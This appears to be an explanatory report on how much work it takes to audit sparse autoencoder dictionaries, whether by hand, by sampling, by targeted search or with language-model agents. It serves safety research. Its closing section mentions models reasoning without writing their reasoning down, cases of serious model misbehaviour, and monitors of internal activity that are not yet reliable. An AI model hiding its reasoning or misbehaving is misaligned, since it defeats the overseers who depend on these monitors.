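In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) both checked labels and ran a full investigation, which are different jobs. They trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers in three models. Two of the researchers then rated 30 random live latents from each of 14 dictionaries, about 420 in all.

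For each latent, the rater looked at the 20 strongest examples, random examples from lower activation ranges, the approximate logit weights, and the earlier tokens and attention heads that contributed most. To count as interpretable, a latent had to show a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones. Depending on the dictionary, between 60% and 97% of the latents passed. The researchers expected mistakes in both directions, because a rater can be overconfident about a mixed latent or miss an abstract pattern.

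They studied a few latents in more depth. One, in a small two-layer model, seemed to predict the word "board" by induction, which means repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. If "chalk" was followed by "board" before, the latent should be active when "chalk" appears again. The team wrote a proxy for this pattern and compared it with the latent's activity, then tested two other readings:

- **The latent detects induction in general.** The team fed the model repeated random text, and the latent was active only where "board" was about to repeat.
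- **The latent is active whenever the model expects "board".** They wrote a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard that stopped after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the latent was inactive. It became active when they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

They also read cases where the proxy detected the pattern but the latent was inactive. In many of them, other text made a different repetition more likely, so "board" wasn't a sensible prediction. Most of the project's experiments ran in seconds or minutes on a single processor, and all could run in under an hour. Most of the project's time therefore probably went into thinking of alternative readings, writing test text and reading the results.

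The project began as a two-week research sprint, which puts a rough limit on how long each in-depth study took. During it, the researchers trained a dictionary, looked briefly at 50 latents and studied three in depth. If two people each worked 40 hours a week, they had 160 hours, so each in-depth study took at most 53 hours on average. The real figure must be well below that because of the other work. Eight hours per study, or 24 in total, is plausible.

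Other manual studies have been about as large as the two rating studies. For *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people each rated one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, for a total of 405 ratings. In a late 2025 project, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked automatic labels for 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B and found fault with 19 labels. They also collected explanations for 27 latents from experts who could write test prompts and steer the model. These studies report how many latents people examined but apparently not how long each one took.

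Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to label a unit carefully, though it may be too low. At that rate, labelling Jermyn's 162 units would have taken 27 hours, less than a working week, which is short for work described as labour intensive.

### Person-years per dictionary

Suppose a careful label takes 10 minutes, a full investigation takes 8 hours and a person works 2,000 hours a year. The work in person-years is then the number of latents times the hours per latent, divided by 2,000.

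In the one-layer dictionary A/1, 292 latents have what Bricken and colleagues call ultralow density, meaning they are active on fewer than one in a million examples and have other unusual properties. Excluding these and the 168 dead latents leaves 3,636. Templeton and colleagues report only the share of dead latents for the three Sonnet dictionaries, so the figures below for those dictionaries include any latents with ultralow density.

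| Dictionary | Latents to examine | Person-years at 10 minutes each | Person-years at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1 | 3,636 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| 1M | about 1.03 million | 86 | 4,100 |
| 4M | about 2.73 million | 230 | 10,900 |
| 34M | about 12 million | 1,000 | 48,000 |

One person could label all of A/1 in about 15 weeks, and a team of 15 could investigate every latent in it in about a year. Just labelling the largest Sonnet dictionary would take 100 people ten years. In one year, the same 100 people could fully investigate 25,000 latents, or about 0.2% of the live ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls it "infeasible" for people to interpret every latent in dictionaries of this size.

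These totals are proportional to the assumed time per investigation. Even if each investigation took a quarter of the time, the largest dictionary would still take 12,000 person-years. The 8-hour estimate would be too low if a typical latent were harder to study than the ones for Arabic script or DNA, which the researchers chose partly because they were easy.

### What makes the total larger

The Sonnet dictionaries cover only the middle of the model. An auditor might well want to know what the other layers represent, and recent open collections cover many layers.

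*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, with three kinds in every layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page dates the release to December 2025. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page lists one of its dictionaries. Separately, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* offers dictionaries that one user trained on code for a newer Qwen model.

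| Collection | Models | Coverage | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 in five sizes, base and chat versions | Every layer, three kinds | About 16,000 or 256,000, and up to 1 million in four layers of each model |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Seven Qwen variants | 14 groups of dictionaries | About 64,000 in layer 15 of Qwen3.5-9B |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B | All 64 layers | 40,960 |

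The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers. One dictionary of about 256,000 latents for each layer and kind comes to nearly 49 million latents. If all of them were live, they would take about 4,000 person-years to label and about 195,000 to investigate. Even the single-user collection for Qwen3.8 has 2.6 million latents, which would take about 220 person-years to label.

Retraining a dictionary can undo much of this work. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons of ReLU dictionaries, only 47% of latents had a close match. If the same share of investigations in the largest Sonnet dictionary carried over to a retrained one, researchers would still have to repeat about 25,000 person-years of work.

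A new version of the model creates the same problem, because its activations differ from the old version's. Fewer labels may be lost if the new dictionary starts from the old one. McDougall and colleagues built the dictionaries for Gemma's chat models by further training those for the base models. They cite earlier work at Google DeepMind suggesting that most latents carry over in this kind of transfer and remain interpretable. But an auditor would have to check whether each label still applied, and at 10 minutes per latent that would take as long as labelling them all again.

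Studying latents one at a time also misses how they act together. A/1 has about 6.6 million possible pairs, and spending 10 minutes on each would take about 550 person-years. Most pairs are rarely active at the same time, so nobody would need to study them all, but a single token with 300 active latents has 44,850 pairs. McDougall and colleagues note that a concept can also be spread over latents in several layers, in which case a separate dictionary for each layer shows only part of it.

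### What would reduce it

Skipping dead latents would cut the time needed to investigate the largest Sonnet dictionary from about 134,000 person-years, for all 33.6 million latents, to 48,000. Bricken and colleagues found that almost none of the ultralow-density latents were interpretable, and suspect that these latents are by-products of training.

Neel Nanda replicated the 2023 work on another one-layer model and found that more than half of the latents were very rarely active. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights, so a single study might explain them all, but Nanda could not work out what they had in common.

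Skipping rare latents is riskier in an audit, because the behaviour an auditor is looking for may also be rare. A latent that is active on one token in 100 million, on average, has about a 90% chance of being inactive on all 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues sampled, in which case they would count it as dead.

Shared tools reduce the preparation for each study. Kissane and colleagues adapted an open-source program that displays a latent's examples and logit weights, and say that Neuronpedia helped them interpret latents quickly. Researchers can also reuse proxies. After Bricken and colleagues had a proxy for Arabic script, they only had to change the Unicode blocks to make one for Hebrew. But someone still has to think of other interpretations of each latent and decide whether the evidence rules them out.

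Studying similar latents as a family could save more time. After investigating the "board" latent, Kissane and colleagues wrote rules to find others that predict a word by induction. They found 586 candidates in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and 450 of these also behaved as expected on real text. One 8-hour investigation and 449 ten-minute checks would take about 83 hours, compared with 3,600 hours for 450 full investigations.

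Similar latents also occur in different layers. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers, they found many latents that represented roughly the same concept. To avoid selecting the same concept twice, they wrote a procedure that compares a latent's direction with the encoder weights of later latents. An investigator could use the same comparison to group latents before studying them.

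A quick check can miss what distinguishes one latent from others in its family. A ten-minute check of A/1/1544 would probably have confirmed the label "base64" without revealing that the latent responds to encoded ASCII text.

An auditor with a particular question can also leave most latents unexamined. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool, SAEfarer, that lets users rank and filter latents to decide which to study. For each latent, it shows how often the latent is active and how often the model makes mistakes on texts that activate it. Someone investigating a classifier's errors could start with the latents that have the highest error rates. This works only if the problem shows up in the ranking, so a latent for a harmful behaviour that never occurred in the test data would not stand out.

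Language models can do some of the work far more cheaply. In 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 to $8,500. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which also runs its own tests, cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent. At those prices, running it on 12 million latents would cost about $5 million to $20 million.

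## Judging a dictionary without inspecting every latent by hand

The argument that nobody can audit a large dictionary by hand is short:

1. A full investigation of one latent takes hours.
2. The largest dictionaries have millions of latents.
3. An audit has to check every latent.
4. So no realistic number of people could carry out the audit.

At 8 hours per latent, inspecting the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary by hand would take roughly 48,000 person-years, since it has about 12 million working latents. Other dictionaries are similarly large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for example, describes one with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

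An auditor who can't inspect every latent by hand can either check only some of them or have language models do the checking. Whether either approach is good enough depends on what the audit is supposed to establish.

### Random samples

Suppose an auditor investigates n randomly chosen latents and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the whole dictionary is faulty, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A clean sample of 162 latents, matching the number of units in the blinded rating study, would therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1.9% with 95% confidence. At 8 hours per latent, the investigation would take one person about eight months, however large the dictionary is.

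But 1.9% of 12 million is about 220,000 latents. If just one latent represented, say, a plan to deceive the user, the sample would have about a 0.0014% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to draw 95% of the dictionary, or 11.4 million latents. Even if 100 latents represented it, the sample of 162 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

A failure rate helps readers judge how far to trust a typical label. Parkhamchuk and Payne found fault with 19 of 50 automatic labels. If those 50 were a random sample, between about 26% and 52% of the labels in that dictionary are faulty, which is reason enough to recheck any label before relying on it. Even a low failure rate wouldn't support a guarantee that no latent represents deception, because that is a claim about every latent.

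The bound also holds only if the auditor recognizes every fault. If an investigation detected only half of the faulty latents, finding no faults in a sample of n latents would rule out only fault rates above 6/n.

### Searching for a named concept

Templeton and colleagues didn't rely on random samples to find latents for particular concepts. They used several kinds of targeted search, each of which can miss something:

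| Start from | Keep | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant prompt | The latents most active on it | Latents inactive on that prompt, or outranked by latents for grammar and punctuation |
| Relevant and unrelated prompts | Latents active on all the relevant prompts and none of the unrelated ones | Latents with low sensitivity |
| A choice between two next tokens | Latents with the largest estimated effect on the choice | Behaviour that the auditor hasn't managed to provoke |
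| A latent already found | Latents with similar directions | Related latents with different directions |

Using several prompts removes many irrelevant latents, but it can easily remove the right one too. A latent that responds to 70% of texts about its concept has only a 17% chance of being active on all five relevant prompts. Some irrelevant latents will also get through. If a million of them are each active on a random 10% of prompts, about six will be active on five relevant prompts and inactive on five unrelated ones.

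Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system that automates this kind of search. Given a request such as "Spanish", it writes groups of prompts and looks for latents that are more active on one group than on the others. It corrects for the large number of latents tested and discards differences that are statistically significant but small. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The latents it kept for languages, code, mathematics and harmful content were all clearly more active on their own category than on random prompts. This shows that the search finds relevant latents, but it doesn't show how many the search misses.

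A dictionary may lack a latent for a concept even when the model has information about it. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarer concepts were less likely to have a latent. The team estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Information about the missing boroughs is perhaps spread over several broader latents, so failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

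If the auditor can name the concept and collect examples of it, a dictionary may not be the best tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so latents are at a disadvantage.

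### Labels and scores from language models

In the usual automatic method, one language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a label for it. A second model uses the label to predict where the latent is active in new passages. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score.

In the original version, called simulation, the second model predicts an activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tested cheaper versions. In detection, the model only predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Both cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

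Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to labelling every latent. In 2024, EleutherAI could label 1.5 million latents for $1,300 to $8,500, while earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At the newer rates, labelling 12 million latents would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000, compared with $1.6 million before.

It is less clear whether the scores can be trusted. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human scores, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, fuzzing and human scores would agree about three-quarters of the time on which of two random latents has the better label. That is good enough to compare large groups of latents, but not to rely on the score of a single latent.

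*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for whole dictionaries. Two of them failed badly. At some settings they fell during training, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. The automatic labelling score was much more stable. Five runs on the same dictionary averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But among dictionaries that differed in a single setting, differences in this score came mostly from the random starting point and when training stopped.

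A stable score can also be consistently wrong. Chanin could check several other scores against artificial data with known features, but not this score, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. The earlier finding that latents from some random networks score about as well as those from trained ones is a reason to be cautious.

The wrong settings can make a judge no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of protein, four of which activated a latent, and asked it to find the one that didn't. On 20 test cases that each involved a single amino acid, Claude was right 17% of the time when its answer was limited to 16 tokens, compared with 20% expected from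 guessing. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time.

Even then, the judge seemed to rely on little besides which amino acids were highlighted. Across all trials, a simple rule that used nothing else was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Claude. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. When a language model described these 17 latents, everything it wrote about the amino acid was correct, but only 11 of 16 testable claims about the context were supported by expert annotations. One of these scores could therefore be mistaken for evidence that a latent represents a zinc-binding site, for example, when it mostly shows that the latent tends to activate on histidine.

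### Deciding which latents to study

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether they could predict which latents are worth checking with a language model. They measured how closely each latent's direction reappeared in two more dictionaries trained from different random starts. Of 141 latents, 17 were stable, and nine of those (53%) passed the odd-one-out test, compared with 12% of all 141. Checking only the stable latents reduced the cost of finding each passing one from $1.69 to $0.33, not counting the cost of training the additional dictionaries.

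A simpler filter did better. It kept latents if at least half of their active positions were the same amino acid. This selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17 that passed, and needed only one dictionary. However, Jedryszek and Crook thought of the filter after seeing the results, and it may work well mainly because it selects for a consistent amino acid, which the judge also favors.

The latents that the stability filter discarded matter more to an auditor than the ones it kept. Five of the passing latents responded to sites with a known function, and the filter kept only one of them. It discarded a latent for a particular histidine in kinases, a family of enzymes. In proteins containing the three-letter pattern that includes this histidine, the latent was active only at that histidine. Latents that reappear reliably tend to represent common, simple properties, while an auditor is often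 looking for something rare and specific.

### Agents that test their own explanations

Whether a person or a machine writes a label from examples, its weakness is that nobody has tried to refute it. Since 2025, several groups have built AI agents, such as SAGE, that try to refute their own explanations by testing them on new text.

Han and colleagues, who built SAGE, describe a unit in Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia labels as English negative contractions with "n't". The unit was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". To score a label, they had a language model write new sentences from it and measured the share that activated the unit to at least half its highest recorded activation. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, this share was 12% with Neuronpedia's labels and 67% with SAGE's. But in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, it was only 23% even with SAGE's labels.

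Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label beat the original for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model that did the refining. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent produced up to four refined labels for each latent, and a win meant that any one of them ranked above the original. With four refined labels, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time. Individual cases are more convincing. For instance, the agent changed one latent's label from "knowledge and understanding" in technology to informal French.

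Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built DAFI, an agent that explains both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. It scores each half of the explanation. For the input score, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the latent and some closely related ones that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. If the Qwen unit activated on three of ten prompts written for "n't" and on none of the ten related prompts, the two rates would be 0.3 and 1, and the score would be 0.46. A label that is too narrow also lowers the score, because some of the related prompts will activate the latent.

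The output score measures how much of the increase in token scores the explanation accounts for when the agent steers with the latent. It subtracts a penalty if the explanation also covers tokens that became less likely. Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE and with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic:

| Agent | Latents tested | Input score | Output score | Tokens per latent |
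|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | Not measured | 0.80 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, DAFI would cost about 76 cents per latent, similar to Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. Checking 12 million latents would cost about $9 million with DAFI and about $160 million with Claude Code run without a limit. A large AI company could afford the first and perhaps the second, so the cost of labour no longer rules out checking every latent, and the quality of the checks is a bigger problem.

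DAFI revises its explanations until they pass the same kind of test that later grades them, so its scores may be too optimistic. Its verdicts also depend on the judge. A second language model, given the same evidence, agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions about outputs but only 80% of those about how a latent's input and output were connected. Two researchers who rated 40 of these connections agreed with the automatic decisions in 95% and 92.5% of cases. But they reviewed the agent's explanations instead of investigating the latents themselves, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have found the same explanations.

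Checking the output is still worthwhile, however. Among 215 latents that scored well on both halves, 70.7% had different input and output meanings, though the two were usually related. One latent responded to tourism and promoted places such as Malibu and Kauai. For 7% of the latents, Liu and colleagues found no connection. One of these responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". An auditor with only the usual kind of label would not expect either effect.

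### Comparing agents with people

None of these studies had people fully investigate the same latents for comparison. The nearest test covers attention heads and MLP layers rather than latents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on the components that researchers had already explained in six published analyses. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step.

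Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Claude could list the components of one of the circuits and what each did without running any experiments, because it had memorized the published findings. But its performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with scrambled ones, so memory wasn't the whole explanation. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. One attention head had the published label "previous-token head", but in 150 new examples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with this label would lose points.

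The Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge latents would be poor test cases because the training text of any recent model probably includes the papers about them. A fairer test would use a new dictionary. People and agents would investigate the same latents separately, and someone else would then score both sets of explanations on text that neither group had seen.

### What an audit is for

Even a perfect check of all 12 million latents could miss something dangerous that the model represents, because a dictionary doesn't capture everything in the model. The missing boroughs are one example of this, and the Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. This weakens the strongest reason for checking every latent, which is that a model might represent something dangerous that nobody would think to search for. Full coverage is therefore less valuable than it first appears, whether people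 or machines do the checking.

Two of the teams most associated with aiming for full understanding have since moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

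Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified beforehand. The researcher chooses an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, and the dictionary supplies candidate concepts that might predict it, such as surprise. They suggest using the same method to find concepts that bias a model's decisions. Wang and colleagues did this kind of search for latents related to misalignment, narrowing 2.1 million candidates to ten.

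Ten latents are few enough to study closely, and a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. But discovery works only when the outcome varies in the data. If a model behaves well in every test, there is no bad behaviour for any latent to predict. A discovery is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Anthropic's current priorities are closer to monitoring and explaining particular incidents. Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. There have also been more cases of serious misbehaviour to explain, and the explanation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

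Explaining an incident takes far less work than auditing a dictionary. In the Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Labelling them all by hand, at 10 minutes each, would take at most about 50 hours. Ranking them by estimated effect on the action could reduce this to a few full investigations. The investigators would still have to choose the right token, and the dictionary might lack a latent for the concept that mattered.

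A monitor needs only a few well-understood signals, which could come from latents, classifiers or other tools, but their error rates have to be very low. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 80% of the harmful ones but also goes off by mistake in 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch eight of the ten harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Lindsey reports that monitors at Anthropic are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
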